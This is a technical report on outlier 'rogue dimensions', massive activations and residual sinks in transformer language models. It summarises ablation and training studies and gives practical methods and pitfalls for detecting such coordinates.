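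### Zeroing a coordinate in every layer or in one

In BERT-type models, each layer ends with a LayerNorm that acts on the residual stream itself, so setting its weight and bias to zero for one coordinate makes that coordinate zero in the next layer's input. Kovaleva and colleagues did this in all layers at once and measured the models' loss on predicting masked words. In BERT-base, removing the more important of the two outliers raised the loss from 2.30 to 3.33, and removing both raised it to 4.53. Removing two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, removing all the outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, which means that the typical probability of the correct word fell by a factor of about 350.

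Removing the outliers also hurt performance on other tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on a set of language-understanding tests and then removed both outliers, which lowered its score by 44.1 points on a test of sentence similarity and 32.3 on a test of grammatical acceptability. Removing coordinate 308 alone lowered similarity by 23.4 points and grammar by 2.2, while removing 381 alone lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2. When they removed both before fine-tuning, the model largely learned to do without them and ended up only 0.7 to 2.9 points worse across the tests.

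Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from one layer at a time, in the last four layers of each model. They measured the influence of coordinate $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

$$I(i,\ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid h_\ell^i = 0)\big)$$

where $P(s)$ is the model's predicted distribution for input $s$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the ablation changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. Over 10,000 predictions per model, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no influence. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often did affect predictions more than ordinary coordinates, but nowhere near in proportion to their size.

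| Experiment | Coordinates zeroed | Layers | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT-base | 2 | All | Loss 2.30 → 4.53 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, XLNet | 2 | All | Loss 5.2 → 8.4 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, GPT-2 large | 1 | All | Loss 3.0 → 3.2 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, GPT-2 large | 6 | All | Perplexity over 300 times higher |
| Timkey and van Schijndel, GPT-2 and XLNet | 1 | Last | Almost no change in predictions |

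XLNet is the most useful comparison because both groups tested it. Removing two coordinates everywhere badly damages the model, but removing one at the end has little effect. Kovaleva and colleagues saw a similar pattern in BERT-base. Zeroing the outliers only in the last layer did not disrupt the model, and the loss rose steadily as they included earlier layers. The two studies therefore agree that the outliers matter less in the late layers. The outliers mainly affect the blocks that come after them, and at the last layer few or no blocks remain.

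The number of coordinates matters too. GPT-2 large tolerates losing one outlier but not six, so testing coordinates one at a time can make a whole group look unimportant. (GPT-2 has no LayerNorm at the end of each layer, and Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the weights through which each feed-forward block adds to the coordinate.)

Zero is also an extreme value for a coordinate that normally stays far from it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues in which setting massive activations to zero severely degraded the models, but setting them to their average over many inputs made almost no difference. The models evidently needed a large value there, but it hardly needed to vary with the input. A coordinate can therefore be essential to the model and still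 contain almost no information about the text.

### Outlier-driven rescaling

Qiu and colleagues propose that rogue dimensions control the size of all the other coordinates by raising the divisor in RMSNorm, an effect they call outlier-driven rescaling. A rogue dimension would also dominate the normalized vector, but its learned RMSNorm weight is tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1, so it contributes little directly.

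Suppose a stream has 2,048 coordinates, the width of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained. In this example, 2,047 of the coordinates are +1 or −1 and each has a weight of 1, while the last has the value $A$ and a weight of 0.006.

| $A$ | Divisor | Ordinary coordinates after RMSNorm | Large coordinate after RMSNorm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
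| 200 | 4.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Raising the large coordinate from 100 to 200 nearly halves the ordinary coordinates after normalization but leaves the large one almost unchanged. With a normalization weight of 1, the large coordinate would have entered the next block as 41 in the first case and 44 in the second.

Qiu and colleagues prove a general bound. Let $r = |h_k|/\lVert h\rVert$ be the large coordinate's share of the vector's length, $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest RMSNorm weight, and $\epsilon$ the large coordinate's weight as a fraction of $\lambda_{\max}$. Then

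$$\mathrm{rms}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big) \le \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}$$

For $A = 100$, $r^2$ is 0.83 and the bound is 0.41, as in the table. If $\epsilon$ were 1, the square root would equal 1 for every $r$, and the outlier could not lower the bound. The mechanism therefore requires a small weight, and trained models have one. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model with a residual sink in coordinate 304, most RMSNorm weights were close to 1, but the weight for coordinate 304 deviated from this in every layer and fell as low as 0.004.

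Attention sinks work in a similar way. An attention head gives each token a weight, and softmax makes the weights add up to 1. If 90% of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a tenth of what it would have been. Massive activations help create such a token. After normalization, the token's residual stream vector has almost all its length in a few fixed coordinates, so its attention key is nearly the same for every input, and other tokens can reliably attend to it.

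If attention sinks and residual sinks rescale different things, then a model with another way to rescale attention should lose its massive activations but keep its residual sinks. The four released models that Qiu and colleagues examined fit this prediction:

| Model | Built-in alternative to attention sinks | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Strong | Yes | Yes |
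| DeepSeek-V3 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | A gate on the attention output | Weaker | No prominent ones | Yes |
| GPT-OSS | Learned sinks separate from the text | None on real tokens | No | Yes |

These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Rescaling may also explain why late ablations have so little effect. Timkey and van Schijndel removed each coordinate by zeroing LayerNorm's weight and bias, which are applied after the division has already shrunk the other coordinates to their normal scale. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same coordinates in every layer, each later LayerNorm received a vector without its usual outliers. This explanation extends the theory to models that Qiu and colleagues did not train, but BERT's LayerNorm writes directly to the stream, so a large weight there helps create the outlier, whereas the small RMSNorm weights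 in newer models suppress it.

Qiu and colleagues do not explain why a model would need to rescale its vectors, but the RMSNorm formula suggests one possible reason. RMSNorm normally erases differences in length, so a token with ordinary coordinates of ±1 and one with ordinary coordinates of ±2 come out the same size. If both also have a constant 200 in one coordinate, RMSNorm divides them by 4.53 and 4.85. Their ordinary coordinates become ±0.22 and ±0.41, which keeps most of the difference in size. This would make a residual sink useful even if its value were the same for every token, though no experiment has yet tested the idea.

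### Training models without large outliers

Qiu and colleagues tested whether outliers are necessary by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and restricting or replacing the outliers.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of normalization | 73 | 2.216 |
| Clipping at 100 | – | Diverged |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
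| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Dynamic Tanh applies the function $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$ to each coordinate separately, so no coordinate can rescale another. With it, the outliers nearly disappeared, but the loss was much higher. The paper reports a gap of 0.259, although its printed losses differ by 0.252. Either way, perplexity was almost 30% higher.

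This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Dynamic Tanh model diverged at the normal learning rate and converged only at about one-ninth of it, which may account for part of the gap. Normalization also isn't always necessary, since the 7-billion-parameter model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained without RMSNorm had no worse perplexity. Gates repaired much of the damage, which supports the rescaling theory more directly. With gated attention, the Dynamic Tanh model could train at the normal learning rate, and adding another gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer narrowed its gap to the corresponding RMSNorm model from 0.084 to 0.018.

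Clipping keeps the normalization but caps the values in the stream throughout training. Without gated attention, a cap of 100 or lower made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and a final loss 0.006 higher. With gated attention, residual sinks were the main outliers left, and preventing them with a cap as low as 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, or about 0.3% in perplexity. That difference may be within the variation between training runs. The instability thus seems to come mainly from capping the massive activations that support attention sinks.

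PreAffine and GatedNorm give the model another way to rescale. PreAffine multiplies the stream by a learned vector $\lambda_1$ just before normalization:

$$\mathrm{PreAffineRMSNorm}(x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1 \odot x)$$

The model can then produce an outlier temporarily, by enlarging a coordinate during normalization, without storing a large value in the residual stream. In one trained model, the entry of $\lambda_1$ for coordinate 1326 had grown to 7.19, while the ordinary RMSNorm weight for the same coordinate was 0.06.

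GatedNorm removes the need for it. After RMSNorm has produced a vector $y$, a small network computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each coordinate:

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y$$

Here $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces $y$ to as few as 16 numbers, swish is another name for SiLU, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. In 24.6-billion-parameter models, both methods eliminated the persistent outlier in coordinate 304. The average score on eleven benchmarks was 52.71 with gated attention alone, 52.99 with PreAffine added, and 54.79 with GatedNorm added. When Qiu and colleagues reduced weights and activations to 4 bits, the PreAffine model lost 3.15 points and the GatedNorm model lost 1.36. This is consistent with PreAffine only moving the outliers and GatedNorm making them unnecessary.

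Because GatedNorm's 2,048 separate gates can do more than rescale the vector, Qiu and colleagues also tested a version with a single gate per token, which can only make the whole vector larger or smaller. This version reduced the residual sinks about as much as the full one, while performance stayed close to the baseline. The result is the clearest support for their theory of residual sinks, because the outliers shrank when the model had a direct way to rescale. The full version's performance gain probably comes from its finer control over individual coordinates.

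### A default toward frequent words

Some outliers in the last layer have a different function and influence the predictions directly. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages, each with 100 words of context. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer for at least half of the passages. Then they set all of a model's last-layer outliers to zero and checked how often it predicted the next token correctly.

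| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
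| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outliers lowered accuracy considerably and made the predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the 36 outliers of Pythia-12b and zeroed the other 5,084 coordinates, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was still right 4.7% of the time, because "the" is a common word.

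To see how this works, one can split the score (the logit) that a model gives to each possible next token $t$. It is the dot product of the final vector $h$ with that token's row in the unembedding matrix $U$, so it divides exactly into a part from the set $O$ of outliers and a part from all the other coordinates:

$$z_t = \sum_{k \in O} U_{tk}h_k + \sum_{k \notin O} U_{tk}h_k$$

In Pythia-12b, the outliers add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds against a token they do not favor by about 150. They add just as much to "the" in passages where the model correctly predicts "States", but "States" wins because the other coordinates favor it more strongly. The outliers therefore act as a constant bias toward frequent words, which the rest of the vector has to outweigh when a rarer word fits the context.

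The last-layer outliers in Pythia-12b work differently from the coordinates that rescale. Rescaling needs small normalization weights, so that the outlier adds little to the result, but these outliers tend to have unusually large weights and biases in the final LayerNorm. Most of them are not outliers in earlier layers, so a list of rogue dimensions from a middle layer will miss them.

The last-layer results also seem to contradict those of Timkey and van Schijndel, but the experiments differed. Macocco and colleagues removed up to 38 coordinates together from much larger models, while Timkey and van Schijndel removed one at a time from GPT-2 and XLNet. Small effects from individual coordinates could add up to a large one, as they did in GPT-2 large.

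Not every model uses its outliers this way. In OPT-13b and Gemma-2-9b, the outliers' contributions to the tokens they seem to favor nearly cancel, and removing the outliers lowers accuracy by less than half a point. These are the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, but two cases are too few to establish that as the cause. StableLM-2-12b loses 19 points without its outliers but predicts fewer distinct tokens, so its outliers matter for some other reason. Puccetti and colleagues observed the opposite effect in BERT, which tended to predict more frequent tokens after losing its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in model type and in the definition of an outlier may explain the discrepancy.

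Checkpoints of Pythia-12b show that the preference for frequent words comes before the outliers. At step 500, the model had one outlier and already predicted words such as "the" and "and" too often. At step 4,000, it had 38 outliers, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. By step 64,000, it had 21, and removing them lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The model apparently shifted the preference to a few coordinates later in training.

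### Stability against small perturbations

Fahradyan and colleagues suggest another function, which is to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Their argument starts from networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a simple linear formula (plus a constant) within each. The formula changes wherever some unit's input crosses zero. For a unit with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the distance from a vector $x$ to that boundary is

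$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A very large coordinate in $x$ usually makes the numerator large and moves the vector away from the boundary, so a small perturbation is less likely to switch the unit on or off. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough coordinate keeps the vector any chosen distance from every boundary, provided each unit gives that coordinate enough weight.

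In experiments on image classifiers, a small GPT model and the Pythia models, large activations grew during training at about the same time as the networks became more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small perturbations designed to cause errors. In the text models, the attacks perturbed the token embeddings. The researchers also zeroed the largest activations in three trained models and measured consistency, the percentage of predictions that stay the same under attack.

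| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ViT Tiny (images) | None | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia-160m | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

The table confirms that trained models depend on a few large activations, but the link to robustness is less certain. Zeroing these activations did so much general damage that predictions might have become unstable for other reasons. The proof also leaves out attention and normalization. Its main condition often seems to fail in large language models, judging by the RMSNorm weights Qiu and colleagues measured. With a weight of 0.004 or 0.006, the next block receives almost nothing from the outlier, so the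 outlier can hardly push the block's units away from their boundaries. Normalization is a simpler explanation for robustness in such models, because a large coordinate raises the divisor, which shrinks any perturbation to the other coordinates.

In GPT and Pythia, Fahradyan and colleagues found the large activations at every token, not just the first. Many of these "massive activations" are closer to what this report calls residual sinks, and the results may not apply to models such as LLaMA-2, where the large activations appear at only a few tokens.

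### Removing a coordinate from a copy or from the model

Researchers who measure cosine similarity or train a probe usually save activations to a file and work on that copy. Deleting a rogue dimension from the copy doesn't affect the model's computation, but zeroing the coordinate during the forward pass does, because every later block receives the altered vector. In the example with a coordinate of 100, zeroing it would raise the ordinary coordinates in the next block's input from 0.41 to 1.00, even though the block hardly used the large coordinate.

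These experiments show harm only from changes made inside the model. Kovaleva and colleagues, Macocco and colleagues, and Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed coordinates while the model was running, and Qiu and colleagues clipped them during training. The results give no reason to keep a rogue dimension in a saved copy of the activations. If its value is nearly constant, it carries little information about any particular input, even if the model depends on it.

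Deleting a rogue dimension can discard information, even if it is deleted only from a copy of the activations. In Pythia-12b, the values of many last-layer outliers correlate with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict, and some outlier dimensions contain information about a task's labels that a probe could use. Whether to keep these dimensions depends on what the researcher wants to measure, not just on whether the model relies on them.

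Steering always changes the forward pass, but zeroing a coordinate of the steering vector leaves the model's own value there intact, while zeroing the same coordinate of the residual stream removes it. If an experiment requires overwriting a massive activation, the results of Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest using its average value instead of zero.

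## How to find the rogue dimensions in a model

Almost any ranking by size puts the rogue dimensions at the top, but telling their types apart is harder. A coordinate that is huge at one token per passage can have the same overall standard deviation as one that varies widely across all tokens, and the two need different corrections. The search therefore needs two passes over the same activations, one with all tokens and one without the tokens that have massive activations.

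### Recording the activations

The text used to find rogue dimensions should resemble the text the probe or steering vector will later be used on, and its passages should be the same length as those in that text. The first token makes up a larger share of a short passage, so results from long passages may not carry over to single sentences.

The sample doesn't need to be large. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-13B over 100 passages of 4,096 tokens and found a mean of −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) cites this low variation across inputs to justify its sample size. Finding coordinates that respond to the topic or to rare words takes more text.

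The first step is to record the residual stream at every layer, even if the probe will use only one, after the layer has added its output and before the next normalization. BERT-type models normalize the stream itself, so the closest equivalent there is each layer's output. Recording only one layer can miss rogue dimensions. For example, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that blocks 54 and 55 of Qwen2.5 7B's 56 blocks cancel its massive activations, so the final layer alone would not show them. A middle layer alone would not show most of Pythia-12b's last-layer outliers.

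The next step is to mark the tokens that carry massive activations, because discarding the first position is not always enough. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

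A simple way to find these tokens is to compute, for each token $t$, the ratio that *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* uses:

$$r_t = \frac{\max_k |h_{t,k}|}{\mathrm{median}_k\,|h_{t,k}|}$$

If $r_t$ is in the thousands at a few tokens and modest at the others, those few tokens have massive activations. If $r_t$ is high at nearly every token, the model has a residual sink. It is best to store the first token, any other tokens with massive activations, and all remaining tokens as separate groups.

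### Mean, standard deviation, RMS and maximum

For each coordinate $j$ in a layer, compute the mean $m_j$, the standard deviation $s_j$, the largest absolute value and the root mean square $q_j$ over the $N$ tokens. The root mean square combines the first two:

$$q_j^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} h_{t,j}^2 = m_j^2 + s_j^2$$

Suppose that a coordinate equals 1,000 at the first token of every 128-token passage and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 at the other 127. With all positions pooled, the mean is 1,000/128, or 7.8, and the variance is

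$$1000^2 \cdot \frac{1}{128}\cdot\frac{127}{128} + 1 \approx 7{,}750$$

so the standard deviation is about 88. Without the first token it falls to 1. The coordinate therefore has a massive activation and is not a residual sink, which would have stayed large at the other tokens.

Two other hypothetical coordinates have the same RMS, again with a standard deviation of 1 around the values given:

| Values of the coordinate | Mean | Standard deviation | RMS | Largest value | RMS without first tokens |
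|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 at the first token, near 0 elsewhere | 7.8 | 88 | 88 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Near 88 at every token | 88 | 1 | 88 | About 91 | 88 |
| Near +88 at half of the tokens, near −88 at the rest | 0 | 88 | 88 | About 91 | 88 |

Ranking dimensions by RMS is a good first step because it finds all three, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The second pass identifies the massive activation. The mean and standard deviation then show whether a residual sink is nearly constant or varies across tokens.

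To compare coordinates, you can divide each statistic by its median over all coordinates in the layer, sort the results, and look for a gap. The gap is obvious in LLaMA2-13B, where the largest individual values that Sun, Chen and colleagues report are 1,264 and 781, followed by 51 and 50.5. For Mixtral-8x7B, they report 7,100, 5,296, 1,014.5, 467.8 and 302.8, and the tenth value is still 182.8, so any cutoff is partly arbitrary. In such a model, it is better to report the whole ranking along with the cutoff.

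Each layer needs its own ranking. The learned RMSNorm weights provide a quick cross-check, since Qiu and colleagues found that residual sinks usually have weights far below the average.

A list of rogue dimensions made for a pretrained model may still hold after fine-tuning, but a quick recheck is worthwhile. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five classification tasks with several random seeds. GPT-2 had the same top three outlier dimensions before and after fine-tuning. The lists were less stable for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, where no dimension was an outlier in more than 70% of the runs.

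### What the published rules catch

Published definitions of an outlier give different results mainly because they test different properties. Elhage and colleagues used the broadest definition, which counts a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeds 6. They took that threshold from Dettmers and colleagues, whose full rule also requires the coordinate to exceed it in a minimum share of layers and at least 6% of token positions. A massive activation at only the first of 128 tokens affects 0.8% of positions, so it fails the full rule no matter how large it is. This explains why Sun, Chen and colleagues found no overlap in LLaMA2 between massive activations and the outliers that meet the full rule.

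"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" defines a massive activation as a value above 100 that is also at least "around" 1,000 times the median. This rule applies to individual values rather than whole coordinates, and the word "around" leaves some room for judgment. The paper counts only four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, although the fifth-largest value, 156.9, is nearly 800 times the median of 0.2. The rule also misses residual sinks with values below 100, such as the one in Qwen3-Next.

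Rudman and colleagues count a coordinate as rogue if its variance is at least five times the average over all coordinates. They applied this rule to sentence embeddings, which have one vector per sentence instead of one per token. The rule finds coordinates that vary widely between inputs, some of which were useful for classification. It misses a coordinate that is always near a large value such as 88, because the variance of that coordinate is small.

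Because the average includes the outliers, one huge variance can also keep smaller outliers below the cutoff. In GPT-2, the largest variance was about 3,512. Spread over 768 coordinates, it raises the average by 4.6 and therefore the cutoff by about 23. A coordinate with a variance of 20 would not count as an outlier, even if the ordinary coordinates had a variance of 1. This may partly explain why Rudman and colleagues found only 8 different outlier dimensions across all runs of GPT-2 but 62 in BERT, whose largest variance was 4.87. The number of outliers found by this rule is a poor guide to how badly they distort a measure.

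Using the median avoids that problem. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages the activations of each common token over all its occurrences, then computes each coordinate's RMS over these averages. A coordinate counts as rogue if its RMS exceeds 15 times the layer's median in at least one layer. This rule selected 10 of 768 coordinates in GPT-2, 25 of 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, 14 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B.

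But averaging by token can hide large values. Adler and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens, so if a word is equally likely to occur at any position, a value of 1,000 that appears only at the first position adds about 2 to the word's average. A coordinate that is +88 at half of the occurrences of "the" and −88 at the other half averages to zero. The rule is most reliable for coordinates that are large at most tokens and keep the same sign.

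The table below applies each rule to the three hypothetical coordinates. It assumes that the stream has 4,096 coordinates, the other 4,093 each have a standard deviation of 1, and every layer looks the same.

| Rule | 1,000 at the first token only | Always near 88 | Near +88 or −88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value above 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 6 in 25% of layers and at 6% of tokens | No | Yes | Yes |
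| Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | Yes | No | No |
| Variance 5 times the average | Only if the sample includes first tokens | No | Yes |
| RMS of token averages 15 times the median | Depends on how often each word comes first | Yes | Only if the sign depends on the word |

Two of these tests together cover most cases. The magnitude rule, applied to all tokens, finds massive activations. RMS relative to the layer's median finds residual sinks if it is computed over individual tokens, excluding those with massive activations.

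### Kurtosis as a test without a threshold

Each of these rules needs a cutoff, whereas kurtosis has a natural reference value of 3. For one token's vector $h$, with $\bar h$ as the average over its coordinates, it is

$$\kappa(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)^2\right)^2}$$

The reference value comes from the standard way to draw a random direction, which is to take $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and scale the vector they form to length 1. If every feature points in such a direction, the stream is a weighted sum of Gaussian vectors, so its coordinates look Gaussian too. The value to compute for each layer is the average of $\kappa$ over many tokens, as Elhage and colleagues did.

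One can check the calculation by applying a random rotation to all the vectors and computing $\kappa$ again. Filling a $d \times d$ matrix with Gaussian random numbers and orthonormalizing its columns gives such a rotation. A random rotation spreads any vector over all the coordinates, so $\kappa$ should be about 3 whatever its original value. Elhage and colleagues got almost exactly 3. If one direction dominates every token, a single rotation can give a value 0.1 or 0.2 away from 3, but averaging over several rotations reduces this noise. Some statistics packages return excess kurtosis by default, for which the target is 0.

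The kurtosis test is very sensitive to a single large coordinate. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, setting one coordinate to 10 raises the kurtosis to about 5, and setting it to 30 raises the kurtosis to about 135. At 1,000, the kurtosis is about 4,060, close to the maximum, which is roughly the number of coordinates.

Averaging over tokens can hide which tokens contain the outliers. If the value of 1,000 occurs only at the first of 128 tokens, the average kurtosis is about 35. A coordinate that equals 20 at every token gives the same average. The median over tokens is about 3 in the first case and about 35 in the second.

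One can also compute the kurtosis of a single coordinate across all tokens. In the earlier example, this gives about 126 for the coordinate with the massive activation, 3 for the one that is always near 88 (if its small variations are Gaussian), and 1 for the one that switches sign.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the model has a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that it lacks one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the coordinates would also look Gaussian if they represented features whose strengths were Gaussian. They consider this unlikely because many features are probably absent from most tokens.

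### When principal components are necessary

Neither kurtosis nor the published rules can detect a high-variance direction that is spread over many coordinates. Large values can go undetected this way, as in the shared-rotation model of Elhage and colleagues.

For example, suppose a direction has a variance of 7,750, like the first hypothetical coordinate, but is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. It adds about 1.9 to each coordinate's variance, which raises its standard deviation from 1 to 1.7. None of the rules would pick out any coordinate, although this direction accounts for about 65% of the total variance.

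Principal component analysis finds such a direction. Leave out the tokens with massive activations, subtract the mean vector, and compute the top principal component $u$, scaled to length 1. Its squared entries add up to 1 and show how the component is distributed over the coordinates. The quantity

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k u_k^4}$$

summarizes this as an effective number of coordinates. It is 1 if the component lies along a single coordinate, and about $d/3$ for a random direction, or roughly 1,370 in a stream of 4,096.

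An $n_{\text{eff}}$ slightly above 1 usually means a few coordinates move together. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, and their ratio is nearly constant. If the sample includes the first tokens and these two values dominate the variance, the top component will combine both coordinates, with 74% of its squared length in one and 26% in the other. Its $n_{\text{eff}}$ is then 1.6, and correcting those two coordinates is still enough to handle the component. If $n_{\text{eff}}$ is in the hundreds, the correction has to act on the direction itself.

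Principal component analysis misses a large constant value because it subtracts the mean first, so the mean vector needs its own check. One can scale it to length 1 and compute $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the same way. The mean can be larger than the variation around it. In the last layer of GPT-2, the token averages from Adler and colleagues have a center of length 379, and their average distance from it is only 115.

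### Errors that mislead

The most basic error is pooling token positions, because a single token per passage can then make a coordinate look variable at every position, as in the 1-in-128 example. The other errors come from the software, the number format and the choice of threshold.

Measuring after normalization can hide a rogue dimension completely. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that RMSNorm keeps every value at or below $\sqrt{d}$ before the learned weights apply. With 4,096 coordinates, a value of 2,600 in the stream would become at most 64. The learned weights can then make the rogue coordinate smaller than the ordinary ones, as happened to the coordinate of 100 in the earlier rescaling example.

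This error is easy to make. Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running models, returns a list of hidden states for each layer. For GPT-2 and Llama, the last entry in that list has already gone through the final normalization.

Libraries also differ in whether they put a beginning-of-sequence token before the text. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of models, adds one by default even for GPT-2, whose own tokenizer does not. The massive activation falls on the first token, so dropping that position removes a real word from the data unless the library has added the extra token. Padding short passages on the left also moves the first real token away from position 0. It helps to print the first few tokens of a processed passage before deciding which ones to leave out.

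Low-precision storage causes the largest rounding errors in large coordinates. In bfloat16, neighboring numbers are 4 apart between 512 and 1,024, and 32 apart between 4,096 and 8,192. A coordinate near 8,000 with a true standard deviation of 5 could therefore appear constant. Float16 is more precise but turns values above about 65,500 into infinity, which makes any average that includes them infinite or undefined. Saving in 32-bit format helps only if the model also runs in 32-bit, because converting a rounded number doesn't recover the lost precision.

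Calculating the variance can lose precision even with 32-bit data. A common shortcut subtracts the squared mean from the mean of the squares. If a dimension's mean is 8,000, both terms are near 64 million, where 32-bit floats are 4 apart, so a variance of 1 disappears. Subtracting the mean before squaring, and adding up the results in 64-bit format, avoids this problem.

A single threshold for all layers does not account for how much the residual stream grows with depth. Adler and colleagues measured how far the average vectors of common tokens lie from their shared center. In GPT-2, this distance rises from 2.7 at the input to 114.8 at the last layer. Dividing by $\sqrt{768}$ gives about 0.1 per coordinate at the input and 4 at the last layer, though rogue dimensions account for some of the increase. A threshold of 6 is therefore about 60 times the typical spread at the input but only 1.5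 times the spread at the last layer.

Qiu and colleagues rank coordinates by averaging over all layers, which gives the most weight to the layers with the largest values. This works well for plotting persistent outliers, but it could miss a coordinate that stands out only in early layers.

### How much models differ, and how much samples do

Some models appear to have far larger outliers than others. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded the largest absolute value, mean and standard deviation of any coordinate in each layer of several models. The largest value in Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the values rose gradually with depth to only 30–40 in the final layers.

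They also counted how many principal components account for a given share of the variance in the middle layer:

| Model | Coordinates | Components for 50% of the variance | Components for 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 |
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 | 451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 |
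| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 99.77% of the tokens in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary produce massive activations when placed first in the text, although these results, taken at face value, suggest that Llama 3 has none.

The conflict probably comes from the choice of tokens. Li and Subramani fed in whole sentences but kept only the activations of selected words. For English, these were 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives from 8,415 sentences. When the tokenizer split a word, they used its last piece. Their selection left out punctuation and the beginning-of-sequence token, which Llama 3's tokenizer adds by default. With that default, no recorded word would have been in the first position.

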